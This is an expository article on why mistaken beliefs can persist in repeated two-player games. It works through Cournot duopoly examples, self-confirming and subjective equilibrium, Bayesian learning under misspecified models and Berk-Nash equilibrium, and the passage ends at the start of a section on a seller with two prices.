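# How biased beliefs persist in repeated two-player games

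## What a wrong belief about a game is, and why repetition might be expected to remove it

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which what each person gets depends on others' choices as well as her own. Economists use it to analyse competition between firms, bargaining, auctions and much else, and most of their predictions assume that people hold correct beliefs about how the others behave. This assumption is strong for strangers who meet once, but looks safer for people who meet repeatedly, since each meeting supplies evidence about the other side. Theorists have nonetheless described several ways in which a false belief can survive any amount of play. Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, trace one root of this work to the economist Frank Hahn, who in 1973 proposed that equilibrium requires that new data no longer lead anyone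 to revise her theory, a condition that can hold even when the theory is false.

### Games, best replies and Nash equilibrium

A game in the technical sense consists of a set of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a rule that assigns each player a payoff for every combination of strategies. The payoff is a number that represents whatever the player cares about, such as profit. Suppose two players each pick A or B without seeing the other's pick, and both receive 1 if the picks differ and 0 if they match. A player may also randomise by using a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each available action, such as 0.7 to A and 0.3 to B. The payoff of a mixed strategy is the average of the possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities.

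A best reply is a strategy that maximises a player's payoff against a given strategy of the opponent. Against an opponent who plays B with probability p, picking A earns p on average and picking B earns 1 − p. So A is the best reply when p is above one half, B is the best reply when p is below one half, and both are best replies when p is exactly one half. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies, each a best reply to the other. This game has three: the first player picks A and the second picks B, the first picks B and the second picks A, or each player picks A or B with equal probability.

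Nash equilibrium is named after the mathematician John Nash, who presented the idea in a two-page journal article, *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950). His doctoral thesis of the same year was 27 double-spaced pages long, and by page 6 he had proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium in mixed strategies (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994, *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*).

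In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) treat a player's mixed strategy as the other player's belief about what that player will do. Each player picks one definite action, without having to randomize, and the probabilities describe the other player's uncertainty about which action it will be.

In *Learning and Equilibrium*, Fudenberg and Levine (2009) define Nash equilibrium as a situation in which each player's strategy is a best response to her beliefs about the opponent's play and those beliefs are correct. Aumann and Brandenburger point out that if each player maximises her payoff given her beliefs, knows her own payoffs and knows what the other will choose, then the two choices form a Nash equilibrium. The players need not know that they know each other's choices.

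The conclusion fails without correct beliefs. If each player in the A-or-B game expects the other to pick B, both will pick A and get nothing, even though each chose sensibly given her belief. The theories of persistent error described below keep the first requirement, that players choose optimally given their beliefs, but relax the second, that those beliefs are correct.

### The duopoly example

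The main numerical example is a version of Cournot competition, in which firms compete by choosing quantities. *Biased-Belief Equilibrium* (Heller and Winter, 2020) uses the same version. Two firms with zero costs sell the same product. They choose quantities q1 and q2 at the same time, and the price is 1 − q1 − q2, so firm 1's profit is q1(1 − q1 − q2).

If firm 1 sells a little more, it collects the price on the extra units but lowers the price of everything it was already selling. The net gain per extra unit is 1 − 2q1 − q2. Setting this to zero gives firm 1's best reply, q1 = (1 − q2)/2. By symmetry, either firm's best reply to a quantity q from the other is (1 − q)/2.

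In the Nash equilibrium, both firms' quantities satisfy this formula. Solving q = (1 − q)/2 gives each firm a quantity of 1/3 and a profit of 1/9, at a price of 1/3.

Now suppose firm 1 commits to a quantity q1 first, and firm 2 observes it and produces its best reply, (1 − q1)/2. Firm 1 anticipates this reply, so it expects a profit of q1(1 − q1)/2, which is largest at q1 = 1/2. Firm 2 then produces 1/4. In this outcome, called the leader's or Stackelberg outcome, the leader earns 1/8 and the follower earns 1/16. It is not a Nash equilibrium, because firm 1's best reply to 1/4 is 3/8, which would raise its profit from 8/64 to 9/64. Firm 1 gains from leading only because it cannot change its quantity afterwards.

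Finally, the firms could maximise their joint profit, which is Q(1 − Q) for a total quantity Q and peaks at Q = 1/2. If they split this quantity equally, each produces 1/4, the price is 1/2, and each earns a profit of 1/8. Here too, either firm could earn more by raising its quantity to 3/8 while the other stays at 1/4.

| Outcome | Quantities (firm 1, firm 2) | Price | Profits (firm 1, firm 2) |
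|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/9, 1/9 |
| Leader's outcome, firm 1 leading | 1/2, 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/8, 1/16 |
| Maximum joint profit, split equally | 1/4, 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/8, 1/8 |

### Two kinds of error, and what a player sees

From here on, "the true game" means both the actual rule that turns choices into payoffs and how the opponent actually plays. A player can be wrong about either.

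A player can be wrong about the opponent's strategy. Suppose that firm 2 produces 1/3, but firm 1 believes it produces nothing. Firm 1 then expects a price of 1 − q1, so it produces 1/2, expecting to sell at a price of 1/2 and earn a profit of 1/4. The price is actually 1/6 and firm 1's profit is 1/12, less than the 1/9 it would have earned with a correct belief.

Firm 1 could instead be wrong about how choices produce payoffs. Suppose it knows that its rival produces 1/3 but overestimates demand, believing the price to be 4/3 − q1 − q2. With q2 at 1/3, it again expects a price of 1 − q1. It therefore produces 1/2 and earns 1/12, as before.

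The two firms are wrong about different things, yet they forecast the same prices and act alike. Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, build their framework around this fact. They describe a player's view of the world by the consequences she expects from each of her actions, since these are enough to determine what she does. Her subjective model is the set of such descriptions she considers possible, and it is misspecified if it does not contain the true one.

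Telling the two errors apart requires looking at feedback, meaning what a player observes after each round. It may include the opponent's action, or it may be limited to the market price or her own payoff. Esponda and Pouzo assume that players see at least their own actions and payoffs. A firm with positive output can work out the price from these, so in both cases above firm 1 notices that something is wrong, because it expected 1/2 and got 1/6. Its conclusion depends on what else it can see and what it is willing to doubt.

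A firm that knows the true demand and is unsure only of its rival's quantity can calculate it as 1 − 1/2 − 1/6 = 1/3, so one round of play corrects a wrong guess. A firm that cannot see its rival's output and is certain that the price is 4/3 − q1 − q2 instead calculates that firm 2 produces 4/3 − 1/2 − 1/6 = 2/3. Its best reply under that belief is (4/3 − 2/3)/2 = 1/3. If firm 2 is still producing 1/3, the price is now 1/3, and the firm again calculates that its rival produces 2/3. From then on, every price matches what the firm expects. It has overestimated demand and its rival's output by the same amount, so it cannot detect either error from prices alone, however many rounds it plays. If someone published firm 2's output, the firm would expect a price of 2/3, see 1/3, and immediately abandon its belief.

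These two errors do the firm no harm, because it correctly forecasts the price that each quantity it might produce would fetch (2/3 − q1) and so ends up at the Nash quantity. Esponda and Pouzo give a similar example in which a government thinks that unemployment responds to inflation, when it responds only to inflation that the public did not expect. In equilibrium, the government chooses the same policy as one that understands the difference. Other errors do change behaviour, and a player's behaviour can affect the feedback she receives. For example, a buyer who learns an object's value only when a seller accepts her offer gets evidence only from sellers who were willing to sell at that price.

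### Who meets whom

Repetition can mean that the same two players meet again and again, like two firms that share a market for years, or that each round matches people at random with strangers from large populations. Nash had already considered the second setting in his thesis. Kuhn and colleagues note that its last pages give two interpretations of equilibrium. In the first, equilibrium is the prediction that rational players would make about each other. In the second, which Nash called "mass action", the frequencies of actions in a population play the role of mixed strategies. If two thirds of the possible opponents always play one action and one third always play another, a player who meets them at random faces a mixed strategy even though none of them randomises.

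The difference matters because a player who will meet the same opponent tomorrow has a reason to influence her. Suppose both firms in the duopoly produce 1/4. By staying there instead of moving to 3/8, a firm gives up 1/64 in profit today. This is worthwhile if moving would make the rival return both of them to the Nash quantities, where each firm earns 1/72 less in every later round. Fudenberg and Levine explain that under anonymous random matching in a large enough population, a player is unlikely to meet her current opponent again for a long time, or even to meet anyone who has played someone who played her, so it is not worth sacrificing payoff now to influence an opponent's future play.

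Most learning models relevant to persistent error leave out players' attempts to influence their opponent's future play, even in some cases where the same players meet every round. In Esponda and Pouzo's main model, a fixed set of players repeat the game, and each believes that her environment is stationary and maximises her payoff for the current round. They acknowledge that this leaves out repeated-game considerations, and they offer a version with large populations in which players have almost no incentive to influence one another. The simplification matters for two firms in a long rivalry, because results from these models apply to them only to the extent that neither firm sets its current quantity to influence its rival's later choices.

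### Why repetition should help

The statistical case for expecting errors to disappear is strong. For example, an opponent might play A half the time, while a player considers two possibilities, that the frequency of A is 50% or that it is 75%. Each round she uses Bayes' rule to update the odds in favour of 50%, multiplying them by the ratio of the observed action's probability under 50% to its probability under 75%. The logarithm of these odds rises by about 0.14 a round on average. After 100 rounds it is around 14, which means odds of more than a million to one, though luck can move that figure a good deal in either direction. Esponda and Pouzo set out the general result that a Bayesian learner whose model contains the truth ends up believing it, given enough independent observations from an unchanging source and some technical conditions.

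Opponents who are also learning change their behaviour over time, but simple rules can still work. The article *Belief Learning* uses that term for models in which each player forecasts the opponent's behaviour from the history of play and optimises against that forecast. It names the best-response dynamics of the nineteenth-century economist Cournot as the earliest example. In the duopoly, suppose each firm expects its rival to repeat last round's quantity. If both start at 1/2, they move to 1/4, then 3/8, then 5/16. Each forecast is wrong, but the distance from 1/3 halves every round, so the errors soon become negligible.

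Fudenberg and Levine report that in laboratory experiments, play after several rounds of a game is often much closer to equilibrium than play in the first round. They add that, in theory, if players see their opponents' strategies after every round, meet a series of anonymous opponents, and follow fairly simple learning rules, any state in which play settles must correspond to an equilibrium.

However, play does not always settle. Fictitious play is a learning rule under which a player treats the past frequencies of the opponent's actions as the probabilities of the next one. Fudenberg and Levine apply it to the A-or-B game above, with the same two players in every round. Each starts with a weight of 1 on the other choosing A and about 1.41 on B, and adds 1 to the weight of whichever action she sees. At first both expect B, so both pick A. That raises the weight on A to 2, so both pick B,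 and they keep switching together, earning 0 every round. Each believes that the other is choosing at random, with probabilities that approach one half for each action. This belief is right about the long-run average but useless for predicting the next round. Fudenberg and Levine doubt that real players would keep believing in stationarity when it fails so visibly. The objection is fair, but it assumes that players are willing to look for a pattern their model does not contain.

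Heller and Winter ask why players in theories of distorted belief do not correct their beliefs if they can work out the truth afterwards. One answer is that the players' observations do not reveal the error. Play may never reach the situations in which the belief would prove false, as in self-confirming equilibrium. Or the player's model may exclude the truth, so that she settles on the belief within the model that best fits the data, as in Berk-Nash equilibrium.

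The other kind of answer is that the error can be profitable. Firm 1's belief that its rival produced nothing lowered its profit when firm 2 stayed at 1/3. But if firm 2 recognises that firm 1 will produce 1/2 in any event, and best-replies with 1/4, firm 1 earns the leader's profit of 1/8, more than the 1/9 each firm would earn if both had correct beliefs. Firm 1 could see in every round that the price is 1/4 when it expected 1/2, but correcting the belief would lower its profit. Heller and Winter define a biased-belief equilibrium as a pair of distortions that neither player could profitably replace, together with the resulting play. A related argument applies to whole populations. In *Which misspecifications persist?*, Fudenberg and Lanzani let models spread when they lead to better actions. They find that a wrong model can persist against one that fits the data better if people who switch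 to the better-fitting model then choose actions that earn less.

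## Beliefs that observed play never contradicts

A firm decides every year whether to enter a market that another firm, the incumbent, has to itself. If it stays out, it earns 0 and the incumbent earns 2. If it enters, the incumbent can share the market, which gives each firm 1, or start a price war, which leaves the entrant with −1 and the incumbent with 0. The incumbent would in fact share, but the first firm expects a price war, so it stays out. Each year it sees the incumbent trading alone, as it expected.

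The entrant's mistake lasts because it keeps the entrant from taking the one action that would expose it. In *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* (2009), Fudenberg and Levine contrast this with mistakes that make a bad option look good, which people discover when they try the option and see the results. A belief that makes a good option look bad can last much longer, because people avoid the option and get no new data about it.

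### Conjectural, self-confirming and subjective equilibrium

Pierpaolo Battigalli and other economists began to formalise this idea in the late 1980s under the name conjectural equilibrium. The definition uses a feedback function F, which gives the message a player receives after each combination of strategies. Suppose player 1 uses strategy s1 and the opponent's actual mixed strategy is σ. Player 1 may believe that it is some other mixed strategy, σ′, provided that for every message m

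probability of F(s1, s2) = m when s2 follows σ′ = probability of F(s1, s2) = m when s2 follows σ.

In a conjectural equilibrium, each player plays a best reply to a belief that passes this test. Player 1's own strategy appears on both sides, so the test covers only the messages she receives while playing s1. An entrant that stays out receives the same message whatever the incumbent plans, so every belief about the incumbent passes. If it entered every year, only the correct belief would pass.

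Fudenberg and Levine introduced the term self-confirming equilibrium in a 1993 article of that name. They kept the requirement that each player best-replies to her beliefs, but required those beliefs to be correct only about situations that arise when everyone follows the equilibrium. They considered players who see the moves their opponents make but not the moves those opponents would have made in situations that did not arise. Later authors allow other kinds of feedback, and Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2015), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium and Model Uncertainty*, use the two terms for the same concept.

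Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proposed subjective equilibrium, which applies to the repeated game as a whole. Players care about future payoffs, and each has a belief about the opponent's entire plan, including how the opponent would respond to each possible history. In *Subjective Equilibrium in Repeated Games* (1991), each player's plan must be a best reply to her belief, and her belief must give each possible course of play the same probability as the players' actual plans do.

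In the duopoly, for example, suppose both firms produce 1/4, each sees the other's output, and each believes that if it ever produced more, its rival would switch to the Nash quantity of 1/3 forever. As worked out earlier, a firm that produced more would gain 1/64 once and, if its belief is right, lose 1/72 in every later round. A firm that values next round's profit at δ times this round's therefore stays at 1/4 whenever δ is at least 9/17, or about 0.53. The rival might intend to ignore any increase, but neither firm finds out because neither ever produces more. A player in a standard self-confirming equilibrium does not weigh future losses this way, because she considers only the current round.

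In *Subjective Games and Equilibria* (1993), Kalai and Lehrer went on to let players be wrong about the game as well as about each other. Each player relies on their own assessment of the game instead of objective knowledge of it. The paper applies this idea to repeated Cournot competition, among other cases.

### A duopoly in which neither firm knows its effect on the price

In the duopoly example, each extra unit that firm 1 sells lowers the price by 1. Suppose neither firm knows this. Each sees only its own output and the price, and thinks that every extra unit it sells lowers the price by b. If firm 1 has been producing q1 at a price of p, it believes that a quantity x would sell at p − b(x − q1). When x equals q1, the predicted price is p for any b. So as long as output stays constant, the data fit b = 2 as well as b = 1/2.

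Firm 1 is content with its output when it sees no gain from selling slightly more. An extra unit brings in p and, in the firm's view, takes b off the price of the q1 units it already sells, so it stops where p = b × q1. If both firms hold the same b, they produce the same quantity q and the price is 1 − 2q. Then 1 − 2q = bq, which gives

q = 1/(2 + b).

| Believed price effect, b | Quantity per firm | Price | Profit per firm |
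|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2/5 | 1/5 | 0.08 |
| 1 (correct) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.111 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 0.111 |

Firms that underestimate their effect on the price produce too much and lower their own profits. Firms that overestimate it produce less, and at b = 2 they choose the quantities that maximise joint profit, without any agreement or threat. If they overestimate it further, profits fall again.

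The firms can also hold different beliefs. If firm 1 thinks b is 1/2 and firm 2 correctly thinks it is 1, firm 1 produces 1/2 and firm 2 produces 1/4 at a price of 1/4, the same outcome as if firm 1 were the leader and moved first. This happens because b can also represent a belief about the rival. If a firm knows the demand curve but thinks its rival will cut output by half a unit for each unit the firm adds, it expects each added unit to lower the price by only 1/2. This belief is correct for a leader, whose follower observes its quantity and best-replies, but wrong for firm 1, which still earns the leader's profit of 1/8.

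A firm that varied its output would discover the error if its rival's output stayed fixed. Suppose both firms believe that b = 2 and produce 1/4, and firm 1 tries 3/8 for one round. It expects a price of 1/4 and a profit of about 0.094, but finds a price of 3/8 and a profit of about 0.141. The price fell by 1/8 when output rose by 1/8, so b must be 1. But if both firms raise output by 1/8 in the same round, the price falls by 1/4, and each firm takes this as confirmation that b = 2. Firms that always change output together could therefore keep the wrong belief however often they experiment.

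### When the outcome is a Nash equilibrium anyway

In many games, allowing players to hold false beliefs that play never contradicts does not change the long-run outcome. When two players move simultaneously, once per round, and see each other's actions, each observes the opponent's whole strategy for that round, so no unobserved part is left to hold false beliefs about. Fudenberg and Kamada note that if play in such a game converges, the long-run outcome should be a Nash equilibrium.

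Battigalli and colleagues prove that self-confirming and Nash equilibrium coincide whenever players observe their own payoffs and what they can infer about the opponent does not depend on their own choice. Players do not have to see the opponent's action. Duopolists who know the demand curve meet these conditions even if they see only the price, because each firm can infer total output from the price and subtract its own to find its rival's. Duopolists who do not know the curve's slope fail them, because a firm cannot infer from the price at one output what the price would be at another.

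In games where players move in sequence, players can hold false beliefs about moves that never happen, but with two players a Nash equilibrium can often produce the same outcome. For example, an entrant may stay out of a market because it wrongly expects the incumbent to start a price war. If the incumbent did plan to fight, the observed play would be the same, because entry never occurs. Staying out would then be a best reply to the incumbent's plan, and the plan would not lower the incumbent's payoff because the incumbent would never have to carry it out. The two strategies would therefore form a Nash equilibrium. The same construction works for two-player games generally. It keeps the observed play and has each player respond to any departure as the other expected. With three players it can fail, because two of them may expect incompatible responses from the third.

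Fudenberg and Levine (2009) report that Battigalli established this result for two-player games in which the players know the odds of any chance events. The 1993 article contained a broader theorem, for any number of players, about when a self-confirming equilibrium has a Nash outcome. Kamada (2010), in *Strongly Consistent Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, disproved that theorem with a counterexample and proved a replacement with a stronger condition. The corollary for games in which players can always tell who departed from expected play still holds. It covers two-player games, since a player knows whether she herself departed.

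The result has two important exceptions, one of which concerns populations. Suppose that many firms face the entry decision against many incumbents, all of which would share. Half the potential entrants know this and enter, while the other half expect a price war and stay out. Each firm best-replies to a belief that fits its own experience, so this is a self-confirming equilibrium. But no Nash equilibrium has half the potential entrants entering. In a Nash equilibrium they would all have the same, correct expectation, so they would split only if entering and staying out paid equally well. That would require incumbents to fight half the time, but incumbents that face entry earn more by sharing. Fudenberg and Levine therefore distinguish unitary self-confirming equilibrium, in which a single belief has to justify everything that a player does, from heterogeneous self-confirming equilibrium,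 in which different people in the same role may hold different beliefs. The unitary version is the natural one for two firms that meet every year.

The other exception arises when a player has to learn the odds of a random event from experience. She can be wrong about those odds, just as she can be wrong about an opponent, but no change to an opponent's plans would make her right. For example, an entrant might stay out of a market because it wrongly thinks few customers would want a second supplier.

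The two concepts can explain the same outcome differently. Fudenberg and Levine discuss a simplified version of a model by Alberto Alesina and George-Marios Angeletos, in which a government chooses high or low redistribution and an investor then decides whether to invest. Under low redistribution, the investor would invest and the government would get a payoff of 2. But the government wrongly believes that the investor wouldn't invest, which would give it only 1, so it chooses high redistribution and gets 1.5. The investor doesn't invest under high redistribution, and the government never sees evidence against its belief. A Nash equilibrium has the same outcome only if the investor really would refuse to invest under low redistribution, which is less plausible than a mistaken government because refusing would hurt the investor as well as the government.

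This explanation requires the government not to know the investor's payoffs. If it knew them, it could work out that he would invest. Similarly, an entrant that knows its rival would earn 1 by sharing and 0 by fighting can work out that the rival would share. Fudenberg and Levine use the term rationalizable self-confirming equilibrium for the stricter concept in which players reason this way about each other's payoffs. In games with two successive moves and no hidden information, it eliminates the false beliefs described here.

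### Learning to predict the opponent

These definitions describe where learning might stop, and in 1993 Kalai and Lehrer proved a theorem about how players could get there. In their model, two players repeat a game forever. Each knows her own payoffs, sees every past action, starts with some belief about the opponent's strategy for the whole repeated game, updates it by Bayes' rule, and maximises her discounted payoff. The crucial condition is that her initial belief gives positive probability to everything that has positive probability under actual play. This holds if she gives any weight, however small, to her opponent's actual strategy. Each player's forecasts of future play then become as accurate as one likes.

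A player who gives the opponent's true strategy some probability can be badly surprised only a limited number of times. Suppose the opponent follows a strategy without randomising, and the player initially gave that strategy a probability of 1/1000. Each time the opponent takes an action that the player rated no more than 50% likely, the probability that her initial belief gave to the opponent's whole record of choices at least halves. It can never fall below 1/1000, because she gave the true strategy that much probability and it predicts every choice correctly. Ten such surprises would bring it to at most 1/1024, so she can be surprised in this way at most nine times, however long the game lasts.

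A player can forecast play accurately without knowing the opponent's strategy. The two firms that keep output at 1/4 because each fears retaliation predict each other's output perfectly, but both may be wrong about the retaliation. However, Kalai and Lehrer show that when players observe all actions, behaviour in a subjective equilibrium approximates that of some Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. Together, the two results imply that Bayesian players with suitable beliefs end up behaving roughly as they would in a Nash equilibrium.

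The economist John Nachbar objected that suitable beliefs are much harder to find than the condition suggests. In the A-or-B game, players score only if their picks differ, so a player who best-replies to her forecast each round picks A when she thinks B is likelier and B when she thinks A is likelier. If her opponent's strategy is to make the same pick as she does after every history, he always takes the action she rated no more than 50% likely, and her forecasts fail in every round. But if she had given his strategy any weight at the start, her forecasts could have failed only a limited number of times. So she must have ruled it out from the beginning, even though it is no more complicated than her own.

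Nachbar showed that this difficulty is general. In many games, if players' beliefs cover a reasonably broad range of strategies and neither player thinks the other is simpler than herself, the best replies to those beliefs fall outside the range the opponent can learn to predict. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem still holds, but it applies to players whose beliefs already suit each other's behaviour and does not explain how they came to have such beliefs.

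The theorem is also less helpful when players see only part of what happens. A player may then learn to predict what she observes but still be wrong about what causes it. For example, duopolists who see only the price may forecast it perfectly with b = 2. Battigalli and Bordoli (2022), in *Strong Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium*, study strategically sophisticated players who repeat a game they observe imperfectly. They find that if the players are able to learn, play approaches a self-confirming equilibrium in which beliefs take account of the opponent's rationality. They do not find that play approaches a Nash equilibrium in general.

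### How much experimentation removes a false belief

A player can discover that any of these beliefs is wrong by trying something new. Whether she does depends on how certain and how patient she is. Suppose the entrant thinks there is a probability r that the incumbent always fights, and otherwise it always shares. Entering once risks a loss of 1, but if the incumbent shares, the entrant earns 1 this year and in every later year. With a yearly discount factor of δ, entering is worthwhile if (1 − r)/(1 − δ) exceeds r, that is, if r is less than 1/(2 − δ). A firm that cares only about this year stays out if it thinks a price war is more likely than not, while a firm with δ = 0.95 stays out only if it is more than 95% sure of one. Dislike of unknown odds discourages players from trying something new. Battigalli and colleagues prove that the set of self-confirming equilibria expands as players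 become more averse to such uncertainty, because players learn the risks of their usual strategy but not those of the alternatives.

In *Superstition and Rational Learning* (2003), Fudenberg and Levine ask which false beliefs would persist despite patient experimentation. In their model, large populations of players meet at random, each player takes part for a fixed number of rounds, and newcomers replace those who leave. Newcomers give some probability to every way that others might behave, and they experiment when the information is worth the payoff they give up to get it. If lives are long, the population can settle only at self-confirming equilibria when players are impatient, and only at Nash equilibria when they are very patient. In the very patient case, if a game has at most two successive moves and no player's own actions tie in payoff, the possible outcomes are those in which every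 move would be optimal if the situation for it arose. The entrant's fear of a price war would not last, because enough young entrants would test it.

Mistaken beliefs can persist in longer games, as a law from the Code of Hammurabi illustrates. A person accused of a crime had to leap into the river. If he drowned, the accuser took his house, and if he escaped unhurt, the accuser was put to death. This deters false accusations if people believe that the river drowns only the guilty. Suppose that it actually drowns half of those who enter, guilty or not, and that the payoffs are 1 to the criminal for a crime, 1 to the accuser for a false accusation, and −4 to either for death. A criminal who expects an honest accusation gets 1 − 2 = −1, so he does not commit the crime. After a crime, an honest accuser gets −2. He believes that accusing an innocent person would give him 1 − 4 = −3, since he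 expects the innocent to survive, but it would really give him 1 − 2 = −1.

The false belief survives because an accuser could test it only after a crime, and crimes are rare. He expects a false accusation to hurt him, and he would probably wait a long time before he could use anything he learned from it, so even a patient accuser does not experiment. Fudenberg and Levine compare this with a belief that lightning strikes criminals. Potential criminals can test that belief in any round, and patient young people would do so, find that lightning strikes the innocent just as often, and go on committing crimes. A false belief is therefore more likely to last when only people who rarely get to act could disprove it. Fudenberg and Levine acknowledge that a criminal might also be the accuser, which would complicate the argument because he would get to act more often.

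Firms set prices and quantities all the time, so the duopolists' error about b looks easy to detect. In their 2009 article, Fudenberg and Levine make this argument against Frank Hahn's idea that firms might keep a price fixed because they wrongly think any change would reduce profits. Firms make many small price changes, their rivals do too, and inflation constantly shifts real prices. Fudenberg and Levine would therefore expect firms to adjust gradually until no small change increased profit.

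More recent work makes this less certain. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* (Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto, 2026) studies a decision maker who repeatedly chooses an action x and observes an outcome α + βx plus random noise. She knows the relation has this form, starts with a belief that rules out no values of α and β, and updates it by Bayes' rule. She still generally fails to learn the slope β.

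In one of their examples, a firm shifts effort x into an advertising campaign at a cost of x²/2. If it maximises its current payoff, it chooses an x equal to its estimate of β. Suppose α and β are both 10, but the firm thinks α is 26 and β is 8. It chooses x = 8 and expects sales of 26 + 64 = 90. Actual sales average 10 + 80 = 90, which matches its expectation. Its payoff is 58, but it could have earned 60 by choosing x = 10. The firm's choice is a best reply to a wrong belief that fits the data best, which is an example of Berk-Nash equilibrium, the subject of the next section.

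Noise keeps changing the firm's estimates, and therefore its actions, but the actions can vary too little for the firm to learn the truth. Its knowledge of the slope depends on the sum of the squared distances between its actions and their average. As its beliefs settle, its actions change less, so it learns less from them and its beliefs settle further. If those distances shrink like 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, their squares add up to only about 1.64 over an infinite number of rounds. Kaji and colleagues prove that when actions respond smoothly to beliefs, and respond to changes in the estimated slope that leave the predicted outcome unchanged, the probability of learning the true parameters is zero. A firm that starts out nearly certain of a wrong belief of this kind is very likely to stay close to it. The result also covers automated systems, including AI agents, that maximise a payoff period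 by period, but not a rule that aims at a fixed predicted outcome, under which complete learning can be likely.

This firm does not value information for its own sake. In *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II* (2026), Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto find that a forward-looking firm experiments more but still fails to learn the true slope. Once beliefs are nearly settled, a small departure from the action that looks best reduces profit very little, but the firm also gains very little from the resulting information. For any discount factor below one, that gain eventually becomes too small to sustain the variation that learning requires. A rational firm can know in advance that its optimal plan will not reveal the true slope.

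Kaji and colleagues' argument differs from Fudenberg and Levine's argument about prices largely because the variation comes from different sources. Fudenberg and Levine rely partly on inflation and on rivals' price changes, while Kaji and colleagues exclude outside sources of variation and say that competitors' actions could change their conclusion. It is unclear whether having a rival would help a firm in a duopoly learn. The rival's changes in output would prompt the firm to vary its own, which might help. But if the firm cannot see the rival's output, it may mistake the rival's effect on the price for its own, as the two firms that raised output together did.

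## The best-fitting belief within a wrong model: Berk-Nash equilibrium

The duopolists who wrongly thought that b = 2 could have corrected themselves with a well-chosen experiment, because they had not ruled out other values. A firm that was certain that b = 2 would interpret every price on that assumption, so no price could change its mind. It would still learn by adjusting whatever it was unsure about until its forecasts fitted the data as well as the assumption allowed. Esponda and Pouzo introduced Berk-Nash equilibrium to describe where this kind of learning can end.

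### The true game and the player's model of it

Their framework separates the game people actually play from each player's picture of it. In the actual game, which they call the objective game, chance first determines a state, such as the strength of demand. Players may receive private signals about the state, then choose actions simultaneously. Each player observes a consequence, such as a price or the number of units sold, and her payoff depends on it and her own action. These rules and the opponent's strategy determine Q(y | x), the true probability that the player observes consequence y when she chooses action x.

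The player does not know Q. Her subjective model is a set of candidates for it, Qθ(y | x), one for each value of a parameter θ that she considers possible. The parameter could be, for example, the slope of a demand curve or how often the opponent plays A. She starts with a prior that rules out none of these candidates and updates it by Bayes' rule. If her model is misspecified, any candidate she comes to believe is wrong.

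### How Bayesian learning selects a belief

Which one she comes to believe depends on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly a candidate predicts the data. Esponda and Pouzo weight it by how often the player takes each action. Without private signals, their formula is

K(σ, θ) = the sum, over all x and y, of σ(x) × Q(y | x) × ln[Q(y | x) / Qθ(y | x)].

Here σ stands for the players' strategies, and σ(x) is the probability that this player chooses x. The logarithm compares the true probability of a consequence with its probability under the candidate, and the sum averages this comparison, weighting each case by how often it actually occurs. K is zero if the candidate gives the right probabilities for every action she takes, and positive otherwise. Actions she never takes have no weight, so errors about them don't increase K.

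Bayes' rule is the reason for using this measure. Suppose the player considers just two candidates, θ1 and θ2. Each round multiplies her odds in favour of θ1 by Qθ1(y | x) / Qθ2(y | x). The logarithm of this ratio equals ln[Q/Qθ2] − ln[Q/Qθ1], and its average over many rounds approaches K(σ, θ2) − K(σ, θ1). Over t rounds, her odds are therefore multiplied by roughly e^(t × [K(σ, θ2) − K(σ, θ1)]). If θ1 has the smaller divergence, this factor grows exponentially and the probability of θ2 falls to zero, even if neither candidate is true.

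Suppose the player from the earlier example, whose opponent plays A half the time, considers only two possible frequencies, 40% and 75%. The divergence is about 0.02 for 40% and 0.14 for 75%, so the logarithm of the odds in favour of 40% rises by about 0.12 a round on average. After 100 rounds, the odds are typically more than 200,000 to one. The player is then almost certain that her opponent plays A 40% of the time, which is false, and further play will make her more certain.

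The best-fitting candidate is not always the one numerically closest to the truth. If the opponent plays A 10% of the time and the player considers only 1% and 25%, she ends up believing 25%. Its divergence is about 0.07, against 0.14 for 1%, because a candidate fits much worse when it assigns a very low probability to something that happens.

The statistician Robert Berk established the general result in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (1966). Under certain conditions, a Bayesian's beliefs end up confined to the candidates with the smallest divergence. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the result to models that no finite list of parameters can describe.

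If several candidates fit equally well, beliefs may never settle among them, as Berk showed with an example. Suppose the opponent plays A half the time, but the player considers only two possibilities, that the opponent plays A 25% of the time or 75% of the time. Each A multiplies the odds in favour of 75% by 3, and each B divides them by 3, so the odds depend only on how many more As than Bs there have been. In a long enough run, As will at some point lead by any given margin, and so will Bs. The player will therefore keep swinging between near certainty of 75% and near certainty of 25% forever.

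### The two conditions for equilibrium

Berk's theorem is about someone who passively observes data from an unchanging source. A player in a game affects her own data, because the weights σ(x) in the formula are her own choices. Her behaviour determines which belief fits best, and her belief determines how she behaves. A pair of strategies is a Berk-Nash equilibrium if for each player there is a belief that satisfies two conditions:

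1. Her strategy maximises her expected payoff given the belief.
2. The belief gives positive probability only to values of θ that minimise K(σ, θ), where σ contains the strategies that she and her opponent actually use.

Nash equilibrium has the same first condition but requires correct beliefs in place of the second.

Esponda and Pouzo prove that every game in their framework has at least one Berk-Nash equilibrium, provided that the numbers of actions, signals and consequences are finite and the subjective models meet some technical requirements. The usual proof for Nash equilibrium doesn't work here because it requires any mixture of two best replies to be a best reply too. A player who mixes two actions gets different data from a player who always takes one of them, so she may form a different belief, under which the mixture is no longer optimal. Esponda and Pouzo instead look for beliefs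 that lead players to act in ways that generate data supporting those same beliefs. They first find such beliefs in a game with small random disturbances to payoffs, and then let the disturbances shrink to zero.

### A seller with two prices

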